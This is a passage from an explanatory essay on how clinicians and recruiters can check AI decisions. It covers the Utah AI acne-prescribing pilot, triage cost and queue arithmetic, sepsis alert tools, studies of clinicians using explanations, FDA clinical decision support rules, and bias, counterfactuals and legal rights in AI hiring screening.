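| Next 400 patients | Every prescription, in weekly reviews after the AI has sent it |
| Later patients | At least 10% of prescriptions, once a month |

The Utah Office of AI Policy says the pilot's app must also block or refer people outside its limits, including anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne. A severe adverse event or critical system failure returns the whole system to full physician review. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*, a local radio report, adds that the app refers patients to a physician when its confidence is too low to recommend a treatment. KDXU describes the final-stage sample as weekly, but the state describes it as monthly.

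Acne is a reasonable place to try this because mistakes usually do little harm. Nolla's chief executive told reporters that the most likely side effects were redness, dryness and peeling. The alternative may also be no treatment, since the company says only about 10% of people in Utah with active acne ever see a dermatologist. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, objects that AI tools shouldn't practise medicine on their own and doubts they can meet the standards that should apply if they do.

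To leave the first stage, the app must agree with physicians in at least 95% of cases and miss none of the conditions that should stop it from prescribing. In a letter about a separate Utah pilot for repeat prescriptions, the American College of Physicians (2026) argued that agreement rates alone don't show that a tool is safe. A tool and a physician can miss the same sign that a patient is getting worse. Reviewers may also defer to a prescription the AI has already written.

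Early reviews can miss rare errors. If the AI makes one serious mistake per 1,000 patients, the chance of seeing none is 90% in the first 100 patients and 61% in the first 500. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser says the company tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. A test of that size would probably include several such mistakes, but it would reveal them only if the cases resembled real patients and someone knew the right answers.

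Small groups present a similar problem. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the original plan for the repeat-prescription pilot, in which physicians would review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. A type of drug that made up 2% of prescriptions might have appeared only five times among the first 250. The state now requires each group of drugs to reach 250 prescriptions before it can move to lighter review.

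Sampling is better at measuring a tool's overall performance than at protecting any one patient. Suppose the acne app writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% are wrong. A 10% sample would include about 12 of the year's 120 wrong prescriptions, which might be enough to reveal a pattern and lead to a correction. No one would review the other 108, and the patients who received the 12 might already have used the wrong cream for weeks.

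Patients in the pilot can request a free telehealth consultation with a physician at any time. A patient whose rash isn't acne could get the error corrected that way, but only if she suspected the app was wrong.

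## Medical triage and other urgent clinical decisions

Doctors in the Utah acne pilot can check a sample of prescriptions weeks later because a wrong cream rarely does lasting harm. A triage nurse has a few minutes with each patient, and someone she wrongly sends to the waiting room may get worse there.

Most US emergency departments use the five-level Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1, for patients who need immediate treatment, to level 5, for those who can safely wait. According to *Machine learning and artificial intelligence*, an overview of medical uses, the assigned levels vary a lot between clinicians and don't correlate well with patients' risk of a bad outcome. More than half of US patients are assigned to level 3, where waits tend to be long.

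### Two unequal mistakes

According to *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes*, a triage rating that is too low can delay care for a patient who needs close monitoring, and one that is too high adds to crowding. The first mistake is usually far worse. In the invented figures used for the checking condition, leaving a wrong green rating in place took 600 minutes of staff time (L), and overturning a correct one took 100 (M).

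The nurse can also move a patient up without asking the software anything. If p is the chance that the green rating is wrong, this is better than accepting the rating when:

p·L > (1 − p)·M

The break-even value of p is M ÷ (L + M), or 14%. When p is close to that value, about six of every seven patients she moves up will turn out not to have needed the upgrade, and she is still right to move them. If a missed emergency were 20 times as bad as a needless upgrade, the break-even value would fall below 5%.

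Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the value of a triage tool. Suppose 10 of 200 patients are urgently ill. A tool that rates everyone as low urgency is right 95% of the time, but its ten errors add up to 6,000 lost minutes. A tool that finds nine of the ten and needlessly moves up 30 other patients is right 84.5% of the time, but its errors add up to 3,600 lost minutes.

### The time budget

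If an emergency department has 200 arrivals a day and nurses spend 90 seconds questioning the software's rating of each one, the questioning takes five hours of nursing time a day. If they question only the 15% of ratings they have some reason to doubt, it takes 45 minutes.

Those totals leave out the effect on other patients. Suppose that at a busy time a patient reaches each triage nurse every ten minutes on average, and an assessment takes seven minutes. In a standard model of a queue, where arrivals and assessment times vary at random, the average wait for triage is:

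s × (s ÷ 10) ÷ (1 − s ÷ 10)

When assessments average seven minutes, patients wait about 16 minutes. Adding 90 seconds to every assessment raises the wait to 48 minutes, because the nurse then has very little spare time to catch up after a rush. Adding 90 seconds to 15% of assessments raises it to only 19 minutes.

Even then, each question adds about 17 minutes to the combined waiting time of other patients. If we count a minute of a patient's waiting the same as a minute of staff time, a 90-second question takes a total of 1.5 minutes at a quiet time and about 18 at a busy one. With the other figures unchanged, the nurse's best choice depends on p as follows:

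| Best choice | Quiet time | Busy time |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the green rating | p below 1% | p below 7% |
| Question it first | 1% to 24% | 7% to 20% |
| Move the patient up without asking | p above 24% | p above 20% |

Crowding narrows the range of error probabilities at which questioning the software is worthwhile, lowering the top and raising the bottom. A nurse who puts the chance of error at 8%, as in the earlier example, should ask with or without crowding, but crowding cuts her expected gain from about 21 minutes to about 4. If she strongly suspects that the patient is bleeding, she should move him up at once without questioning the software.

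### What deployed tools show

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed TriageGO, a triage tool for emergency departments. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* (2022) describes how nurses use it. The nurse asks about the patient's condition and takes vital signs, and within seconds the software recommends a triage level and explains the recommendation. The nurse then decides which level to assign.

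In *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, Levin, Steinhart and colleagues describe software that estimates a patient's chances of needing critical care, emergency surgery and hospital admission. The software recommends triage level 1 or 2 if the chance of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough. Otherwise, it uses the chance of admission to choose among levels 3 to 5. To explain its recommendation, it calculates Shapley values for the patient's details and turns them into ordinary sentences.

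This is a suggestive display, and a nurse can read it quickly. The inputs are age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and active medical problems. They don't include medication, although a recorded heart condition might be a partial proxy for beta-blocker use. The explanation therefore wouldn't settle a nurse's doubt about the earlier patient's normal pulse.

Levin and colleagues compared the 180 days before and after the tool's introduction at three US emergency departments. The share of patients at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the share at level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292, and after adjusting for other changes, they credited the tool with 15.6 minutes of the reduction. Several of the researchers work for the tool's maker. The departments introduced the tool between 2021 and 2023, when the pandemic was still changing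 how people used hospitals, so the comparison may not isolate the tool's effect. It also can't show whether the explanations contributed.

The financial benefit came mainly from treating more patients. Levin and colleagues estimated that a crowded department whose efficiency rose by 5% could pay up to $66.02 per visit for such a tool without losing money, assuming most of the department's costs are fixed. If costs rose in proportion to visits, the limit would be $4.69. A hospital that bought the tool for speed would be reluctant to make questioning compulsory, because in the queue example, questioning every rating added 32 minutes to the average wait, about twice the time that TriageGO saved.

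Sepsis tools allow more time per patient because they flag few patients. Duke University Hospital launched one called Sepsis Watch in November 2018, after more than two years of preparation (*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*). *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that the system updated its risk scores every hour and checked every five minutes for patients who met the criteria for sepsis. On an average day, 14 patients met the criteria and seven were at high risk. Even if the groups did not overlap, a nurse could spend ten minutes on each of the 21 patients in three and a half hours.

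The hospital created a new role, the Sepsis Watch nurse. Themes from the staff interviews in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* included accuracy, the tool's layout, the value of human communication, and gaps in staff's knowledge and understanding. A better on-screen explanation might close some of those gaps, but a colleague who has examined the patient can also answer questions about facts the software never received.

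Another hospital system sent its sepsis alerts to nurses first and let them decide whether to tell a physician. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* explains that nurses open patients' charts often, while an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at once and miss an alert that appears only in an open chart. Nurses passed on about 55% of alerts, and the patients in those cases were more likely to get antibiotics in time. This may be partly because nurses passed on the clearest cases. Even so, the arrangement gives the job of questioning alerts to staff who have more opportunity to do it.

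Staff often complain more about sepsis alerts themselves than about the lack of an explanation. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of research on professionals' views, lists frequent false alarms, low perceived precision, complexity and algorithms that staff found opaque among the reasons for poor acceptance. Some staff valued a prediction most when the patient's data were hard to read or when the alert came with a specific action. If a hospital responded to these complaints only by adding a drill-down explanation, staff would still get as many false alarms and would have more to read about each one.

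### Experiments with clinicians

Most experiments on interactive explanation used participants without professional knowledge of the task. Clinicians can check an explanation against their training and, at work, against the patient. But studies of clinicians are smaller, and few reproduce the pressure of an emergency department.

#### Kidney disease and premature birth

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested a system called AICare with 16 doctors, nurses and trainees in kidney medicine and obstetrics. For each patient, AICare draws a curve of estimated risk over past visits and lists the features that influenced the estimate. Selecting a feature such as albumin adds its history to the curve, and hovering over a visit shows the values recorded then. A language model also writes a short summary with advice.

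Each participant assessed five patients with AICare and five using an ordinary record without AI. The kidney specialists estimated the risk of death within a year, and the obstetricians estimated the risk of premature birth. Participants felt more confident with AICare (3.71 on a five-point scale, versus 3.29 without it) and reported a lower mental workload (41.6 out of 100, versus 47.5). The 12 participants with usable screen recordings took almost the same average time per patient, 118 seconds with AICare and 113 without.

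Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy for eight participants at one hospital. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of correct assessments.

| Group | Without AI | With AICare |
|---|---|---|
| Five senior clinicians | 14 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Three junior clinicians | 11 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| All eight | 25 of 40 | 29 of 40 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The model alone was right about eight of the ten patients, so the group did slightly worse with its help than if they had copied its answers. The fall among junior clinicians could be a sign of overreliance, but it amounts to two assessments. The increase in confidence is better established than any increase in accuracy. This is a reason for caution, because a clinician who is more confident but no more accurate has less reason to ask a colleague.

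Because the comparison group had no AI, the experiment can't show what the drill-down features added beyond the prediction itself. The interviews are more informative. One doctor noticed that the summary had flagged "digestive system disease" although its recorded value was zero. Another said the emphasis on sodium and a hormone she didn't usually consider had "opened up my thinking". A third lost trust when the system weighted a blood marker in a way that conflicted with her medical knowledge. These clinicians could question particular parts of an output because they knew what a plausible answer looked like.

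The senior clinicians checked more than the juniors. They hovered over points on the curve about 2.1 times on average, compared with 0.6 for the juniors, and moved more often between a patient's history and current values. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as the seniors testing the system's logic while the juniors used it to organise their own analysis. That may be right, but only three juniors had usable recordings. The seniors also took longer with AICare than without it (132 seconds against 114), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

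AICare currently lets users look more closely at the evidence but not change it, though Zhu and colleagues plan to add a what-if tool. AICare's tasks were also far from urgent, since a doctor estimating a dialysis patient's risk of dying within a year can usually return to the question the next day.

#### Brief awakenings during sleep

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI with explanations against the same AI without them, a comparison that AICare's researchers did not make. Eight sleep specialists marked arousals, the brief disturbances in brain activity that help doctors diagnose sleep disorders. They worked alone, with an AI that gave no explanations, or with one that did. The AI helped either from the start or as a check on marks the specialist had already made.

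For each suspected arousal, the version with explanations could show which parts of the surrounding 60 seconds of recording influenced the AI. To give specialists less to read, it showed only the ten most important channels and left out weak influences. The researchers also set the AI to miss as few arousals as possible, even if that meant more false alarms, because a specialist can delete a false alarm.

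When specialists used the AI as a final check, explanations improved the median score for finding individual arousals by about 30% compared with AI help without explanations. Reviewing took longer with explanations, and also when the AI was used as a final check rather than from the start. Most participants preferred having the AI's help from the start, and seven of the eight would have adopted the system with few or no changes.

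The improvement fits Fok and Weld's argument, because a specialist can look at the recording and check whether it contains an arousal. When she consults the AI afterwards, she has also formed her own view first, much as in Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs. But the researchers calculated these scores against the clinical standard used to train the AI, so specialists could raise their scores by adopting its habits as well as by correcting real mistakes. Triage may also not allow time for a second reading, as sleep scoring does.

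#### Explanations of medical images

In a radiography study by Prinster and colleagues (2024), summarised by Kraft and colleagues, local explanations based on features of the image made radiologists more accurate and more willing to accept the AI's advice than global explanations based on typical examples did. The type of explanation seems to have influenced them largely without their noticing. This willingness helps when the advice is right but could make a wrong answer more persuasive, and radiologists who haven't noticed the influence can't easily correct for it.

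The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study that measured the value of a prediction separately from that of its explanation. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map. Across 875 readings, the prediction added about 46 correct answers and the heat map about seven more. The second gain was not statistically significant. The surgeons saw the conditions in that order, so practice may have contributed to both gains. The reviewers rated only eight of the studies they covered, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

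*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more favourable result. Explanations improved accuracy, but the AI's advice was correct in every case, so anything that made people follow it more often would have raised their scores. The experiment did not test whether explanations help people reject bad advice.

Kraft and colleagues also cite research by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. In the AICare figures, seniors improved and juniors got worse, but the figures are too few to contradict that research. Experience probably both lowers and raises the value of an explanation, because experts need less help but are better at recognising a reason that makes no medical sense.

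#### What simulated patients leave out

Experiments that use records or invented cases leave out much of the information that clinicians have and models lack. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* points out that a simulated patient has no visible distress, skin changes or unusual responses. One of the AICare participants likewise said the system couldn't capture subtle changes in mental state or swelling. Such signs would give a clinician a specific reason to question a rating, so the experiments may understate the value of questions at the bedside.

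They may also understate how much time it takes to question a result. *Assessing the communication gap* argues that some staff need substantial time to understand and trust a model, and no patients were waiting while its participants, some of whom rushed, completed the questionnaire. A fair test for triage would compare a what-if tool with a plain list of inputs during real or closely simulated shifts and measure the effect on everyone in the queue.

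### The US rule on independent review

US law makes a clinician's ability to question software part of the test for whether the software is a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device, which frees its developer from requirements that can include review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

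1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

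The fourth criterion comes close to requiring interrogability. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), revised on January 6 and reissued on January 29, recommends ways to meet it. Developers should state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. They should explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, so that a clinician can judge whether the data represent her patients. The output should include relevant details about the patient and identify missing or unexpected values. A clinician should be able to understand how the software applied its logic to that patient.

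Most of this is general documentation, and it overlaps with the model card that HTI-5 removes from certified health records. The FDA does not require a what-if tool. It advises putting the most relevant information first and making further detail available, which is in effect progressive disclosure. The guidance is not binding, and developers can use other methods if clinicians can still review the basis of a recommendation.

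#### Why urgent software fails

The FDA does not think software for a critical, time-sensitive decision meets the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the recommendation. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. This bias can lead people to follow bad advice, or to do nothing because no alert prompted them to act. An explanation in an alert can't help with the second problem, because when the software misses a patient, there is no alert to question.

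According to the law firm Covington, the 2022 guidance already kept urgent software under regulation, but it did so under the third criterion, and critics objected that the law's text contained no such limit. The 2026 version moves the limit to the fourth criterion, where it is more clearly tied to the law's wording because a clinician needs time to review anything. Covington notes that the FDA has still not defined "time-critical".

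The FDA's examples show roughly where the boundary lies. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for the software in the first column below if it produces the only clinically appropriate recommendation and meets the other criteria.

| Device requirements not enforced | Device requirements apply |
|---|---|
| Predicting a patient's future risk of heart problems | Predicting the risk in the next 24 hours |
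| Choosing a care pathway for chronic back pain | Choosing one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimating the risk of death in the year after a lung transplant | Predicting death in hospital from near-real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

At a public session in March, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials said that software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke is also a device, as is software that indicates whether to transfer a suspected stroke patient to a major centre. Both fail the third criterion too, because they give a specific diagnosis or direction.

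The officials also said that software does not become a device just because it is used in acute care, and that a prediction about the next 24 hours does not always fail the test. The test is whether the clinician has time to consider the basis of the recommendation. They said a tool built on a language model can pass if it enables the clinician to consider that basis. But a language model's account of its reasons may be unfaithful, so a clinician who has read it may not have reviewed the real basis.

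A tool like TriageGO seems able to meet the first two criteria. The FDA says that vital signs taken at a single visit generally don't count as a pattern, and a patient's complaint and medical problems are ordinary medical information. The fourth criterion is harder to meet, because the nurse decides within minutes and some patients are in immediate danger. A developer could argue that most patients are not, and that the nurse can read a few reasons in seconds. Without a definition of "time-critical", it is unclear whether the tool meets this criterion.

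### When there is no time to ask

The FDA is least willing to let nurses and doctors rely on unreviewed AI tools when they have the least time to question the output. This policy is reasonable if we see the agency's review as a substitute for the questions that clinicians have no time to ask.

Testing software in advance can replace questioning its individual results when a test can reveal the fault, such as a sepsis alarm that misses too many cases. But testing doesn't supply a fact that a nurse has just learned about one patient, such as his use of a beta-blocker. She would need some way to act on her doubt about the result even if the FDA had reviewed the software.

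The rule also gives developers the weakest incentive to build interrogable software for urgent decisions, where a single unanswered question can do the most harm. The developer of a tool for chronic back pain can stay outside device regulation by letting clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. The developer of a sepsis alarm cannot, because the FDA will treat the alarm as a device however clear its explanations are. Hospitals and the FDA can still ask for good explanations, but the exemption gives the developer no reason to provide them.

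A second weakness is that the fourth criterion concerns what developers intend the software to enable, and clinicians may behave differently. For example, they might not open a tool's documentation during a shift, even if it is excellent. FDA officials said they might ask for usability testing when they doubted that a tool met the criterion, but they had no specific recommendations about what that testing should show. Screen recordings like those in the AICare study could show whether clinicians look at the evidence. To find out whether looking helps, a developer would need to include some wrong recommendations and count how many the clinicians caught.

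Developers can answer some of the nurse's questions in advance. Besides stating the most important omission on the first screen, the software could calculate the smallest change in each vital sign that would alter the rating. When that change is small, it could show a line such as "amber if pulse above 103". The nurse in the beta-blocker case would then have what she needed without opening anything, but only because the designer had anticipated her doubt.

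A nurse can also question a triage rating later, while the patient waits. A patient with a low-urgency rating may wait for hours, and the nurse can recheck him when the queue is shorter and take new vital signs. If his blood pressure has fallen while his pulse has stayed at 76, she has a much stronger reason to doubt the rating than she had when he arrived, and she may no longer need the software to tell her what to do.

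## Hiring

Recruiters rarely look again at an applicant whom the software ranked near the bottom, whereas the triage nurse can recheck a patient she has sent to the waiting room. The applicant gets a standard email and may never learn that software played a part.

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes applicants writing CVs with chatbots and another AI system sifting them for hiring managers. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. At the other companies, the software may still influence which applications a recruiter reads closely.

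### How screening tools rank applicants

Some tools start with fixed rules, such as rejecting anyone without a required licence. Others learn from an employer's past decisions and can repeat its prejudices. Many compare the text of each CV with the text of the job description. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The tool then ranks the CVs by cosine similarity:

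similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here *a* and *b* are the two lists, *a · b* is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in *a*. If the job description were (4, 3), a CV at (3, 4) would score 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96 and one at (0, 5) would score 15 ÷ 25 = 0.6. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything to a reader. A recruiter can't tell from the calculation why a CV scored 0.6, but she can delete a line from the CV and see how the score changes.

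Anything in the text can affect the score, including an applicant's name and student societies. Wilson and colleagues simulated this kind of ranking with three language models and looked at who reached the top 10%. For well-paid jobs, the models favoured White candidates over Black candidates 83.5% of the time, over Asian candidates 76.5% and over Hispanic candidates 61%.

### What the recruiter and the applicant need to know

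The recruiter wants to know whether the tool's ranking of applicants fits the job. When hiring for a care home, she may ask whether the tool credited years spent looking after a relative, or whether it ranked someone first for repeating phrases from the advert. She can compare the answers with what she knows about the work.

The applicant wants to know what counted against him and whether the data were right. He can't judge how well the tool ranked other people, but he knows his own history. If the software read "2014–2024" as one year of experience, he would spot the mistake at once, while the recruiter would see nothing odd in that figure.

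A ranking makes advice to applicants less reliable. Suppose an employer shortlists the top 60 applicants, the 60th scored 74, and a rejected applicant scored 71. An extra qualification worth four points would have put him on the shortlist. But if stronger people apply for the next vacancy and the cut-off rises to 78, he could earn the qualification and still miss out.

Some applicants want more than an explanation. In *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020) held workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the UK and the US, using scenarios that included job screening. Participants thought AI applied rigid criteria and was poor at subjective judgments. They valued negotiability, the paper's term for room to go beyond the formal criteria. A what-if screen can show an applicant that a two-year gap lowered his score, but only a person with authority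 over the decision can disregard the gap.

### The applications nobody opens

Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job. If a recruiter spent five minutes examining each applicant's ranking, she would need 167 hours, or more than four weeks of full-time work. Examining only the 60 applicants (3%) on the shortlist would take her five hours.

A recruiter who questions only the shortlist can find weak candidates the tool included, but not strong ones it rejected. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 applicants are strong, and the tool shortlists 40 of them along with 20 weaker ones (the numbers are invented). Five hours of questions might expose all 20 weaker candidates, but would reveal none of the 60 strong candidates among the 1,940 applications she never opened. Giving recruiters explanations on request therefore does little about wrongful rejections, however good the explanations are.

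She could spend another five hours reading 60 rejected applications chosen at random, but on average she would find only two strong candidates. If strong candidates were more common just below the cut-off, she would find more by reading the next 60 in the ranking, but she would miss anyone a data error had put at the bottom.

Rejected applicants could help the recruiter decide where to look for mistakes, because some of them know of a specific one. If 5% asked for a review and each review took five minutes, the recruiter would need about eight hours. Many requests would come from people the tool had ranked correctly, and some people with good grounds for a review would not ask.

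Employers also have little reason to check rejections, because most of the loss from a wrongful rejection (L in the checking condition) falls on the applicant. An employer who already has 40 strong candidates for one post loses little by missing the other 60.

The harm grows when many employers use the same tool. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* reports that a study of one vendor's real recommendations found significant adverse impact on Black and Asian applicants. People who applied for several jobs screened by that vendor were also more likely to be rejected for all of them than if the companies had decided independently. Of those who submitted four applications, 10% were rejected for all four.

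If four employers each rejected half their applicants independently, about 6% of people who applied to all four would be rejected by all four. If the employers shared a tool and used an identical ranking and cut-off, 50% would be. A recruiter who sees one rejection can't tell whether other employers using the same tool have also rejected the applicant.

### Following a biased recommendation

Wilson and colleagues tested whether people would correct a biased tool. They asked 528 people in the US to choose three of five male candidates for interview, for jobs that ranged from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. Of the four qualified candidates, two were White and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Participants had four minutes to choose. They made the first choice without AI, then saw recommendations from a simulated AI in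 three later rounds.

The four qualified CVs were about equally strong, so someone who ignored race should have picked a White majority about half the time. These are the results for high-status jobs:

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often people favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
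| White candidates only | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards non-White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Non-White candidates only | 0% | 9% |

When the recommendations were moderately biased in either direction, people copied the bias almost exactly. They resisted extreme bias only a little. Previous hiring experience made no clear difference. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them.

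The candidates in the experiment were equally qualified, so following the AI's recommendation was a reasonable way to break a tie, and no single recommendation was wrong on the merits. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would pick a weak candidate over a strong one because an AI told them to. The bias was in the pattern across recommendations, which a participant who saw only a few sets could hardly detect. A real recruiter who checks only whether each person on her shortlist can do the job has the same problem.

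Some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing candidates. Stereotypes then seemed to influence them less, and their choices for high-status jobs shifted by about 13% towards Black and Hispanic candidates. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak support for bias training.

The simulated AI gave no reasons, so the study can't show whether an explanation would have helped. An experiment by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2024), which Wilson and colleagues cite, comes closer to answering that. Participants saw an AI's guess at someone's occupation from a short biography, with the words that influenced the guess highlighted. When the highlighted words were associated with gender, participants overrode more of the guesses that matched stereotypes. When the words seemed relevant to the job, participants'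 reliance on the AI reinforced its stereotyped mistakes. Neither kind of highlight helped them tell right guesses from wrong ones.

A hiring tool can discriminate through words that look relevant. If it raises a score for "captain of the rugby team" and labels this leadership, the explanation may reassure the recruiter. A what-if tool would give her better evidence by letting her replace the name and student societies on a CV, leave the work history alone, and see whether the rank changed. But she would have to suspect bias first, and with 60 CVs to read she may never try it. The vendor could run the same test on thousands of CVs before selling the hiring tool.

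### What a counterfactual can prove

Applicants could also use counterfactuals. Designers usually choose them to help someone succeed next time, as in "with one more internship, you would have reached the interview". Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call this recourse. They distinguish it from contestability, which they define more narrowly than most writers do, as giving a person information that gives them grounds to demand that a past decision be revoked. The information must point to a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review, but need not prove the decision wrong.

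A rejected applicant who wants to succeed next time needs a counterfactual about something he can change, while one who wants to challenge the decision often needs a counterfactual about something he can't change and the employer had no right to consider, such as his race. A tool that looks for the easiest route to success next time will tend to leave out the answers that would support a complaint.

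#### Discrimination

Huang and Grote think counterfactuals can help expose discrimination. If an applicant learns that he would have got an interview had he been White, with everything else the same, that may be enough for him to demand a review. It doesn't matter whether race was the main reason or whether some smaller change would also have got him the interview.

Other hiring decisions take more evidence to challenge. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests, and his case led to a discrimination lawsuit. He needed to know that a better score would have changed the result, and to show that his condition had lowered his score and had little bearing on the work.

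An applicant has to test combinations of features as well as single ones, because a tool might treat White women and Black men fairly but still favour White men over Black women. With *k* yes-or-no features, there are 2ᵏ − 1 possible combinations to change, so the number of tests rises from three for two features to 31 for five. An employer who chooses which answers to send can pick harmless ones.

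#### A rule that doesn't fit the person

Counterfactuals give weaker support to an applicant who argues that a generally sound pattern doesn't apply to him. Suppose a tool marks down people who have held many short jobs, because they tend to leave early. An applicant took four fixed-term contracts and completed them all. If he learns that longer jobs would have put him on the shortlist, he can explain why the pattern misleads in his case.

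He has to receive that counterfactual, out of many possible ones, and recognise its significance. That is easy in this example, but in Huang and Grote's medical example, a vegan would need to know that the model links his diet to fatigue through a lack of iron, and that his blood disorder tends to cause an excess of it.

#### Wrong data

Counterfactuals are a poor way to find simple data errors. An applicant with ten years' experience whose record shows too few would discover the mistake if the employer told him that five years would have been enough, but not if it told him that a master's degree would have been enough. Showing him the record and asking whether it is correct is easier and much more likely to work. Employers could do this before ranking anyone, when a correction can still affect the result.

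Huang and Grote propose to solve the other two problems by letting people choose their own what-if questions, up to a limit, with help from a caseworker who knows the law and the model. Behm might not have realised that his condition was relevant to the personality test, but a caseworker could have suggested it. Huang and Grote assume for simplicity that the decision is fully automated. In most companies a recruiter is also involved, so an applicant who proves that the tool was wrong may still have to show that it influenced the recruiter.

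### Employers' objections

Employers fear that applicants who understand a tool will game it. Huang and Grote add that people from privileged backgrounds are better able to do this, which could widen existing inequalities. This is a strong objection to explaining the tool to applicants if it rewards something easy to fake. If copying phrases from the advert raises a CV's score, an applicant who learns this can score higher without being more suitable. That is also a reason to doubt the tool, especially now that a chatbot can tailor a CV to any advert in seconds.

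Some apparent gaming is improvement. An applicant who earns a food safety certificate after learning that it counts is a better candidate for a kitchen job. An employer can also limit gaming by answering questions only after the vacancy closes. Letting applicants check their own work history reveals almost nothing about how the tool scores it.

Trade secrets are a more serious problem for what-if tools. Limiting each applicant to five questions reveals little about the model, but 100 applicants who pooled their answers would have 500. A court or regulator could instead examine the model in confidence. This would protect the secret, but the applicant would have to rely on someone else's questions.

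The third objection concerns computation and staff time. Huang and Grote accept that a single counterfactual takes little computation, but that useful ones may require many queries and a caseworker's time. Showing applicants their extracted data takes much less staff time than answering their what-if questions, and it addresses the errors applicants are best able to find.

Human recruiters often give no reasons for their decisions, and one who skims a CV may not know why she put it aside. Critics therefore also call it a double standard to demand reasons from software, with some justification. But a fault in a widely used tool can affect the same applicant at several employers, which is a wider reach than one recruiter's habits have.

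### Legal rights

Telling applicants that an employer uses AI is much less useful to them than giving a reason for the result, and a reason alone doesn't let them correct anything. The main laws differ in what they require on notice, reasons and correction.

| Law | Reason for the result | Access to data | Chance to correct data | Notice of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Yes, for automated decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes, for automated decisions |
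| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, once it applies to the tool | No | No | Under other articles |
| California privacy rules | Yes, on request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colorado's 2024 act, as passed | Yes | Types and sources | Yes | Yes |
| New York City's audit law | No | Types and sources | No | Yes |

#### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

In the leading European case, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on case C-203/22, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to give her a counterfactual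 by telling her how far different data would have changed the result.

The words "actually applied" seem to rule out a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect the real calculation. But the court didn't require a what-if tool, and a company could comply by choosing the variations itself.

Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrets. Austrian law generally excluded access to information that would endanger them, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The court rejected such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

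The same data protection law covers job applicants, but this right to an explanation depends on an automated decision. A recruiter's involvement doesn't necessarily remove the right. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* refers to an earlier ruling, SCHUFA, under which producing a score can count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A vendor's ranking that recruiters nearly always follow might meet that test. Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that recruiters may follow rankings this closely without intending to, but an applicant would need evidence about the employer who rejected him.

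#### Article 86 of the AI Act

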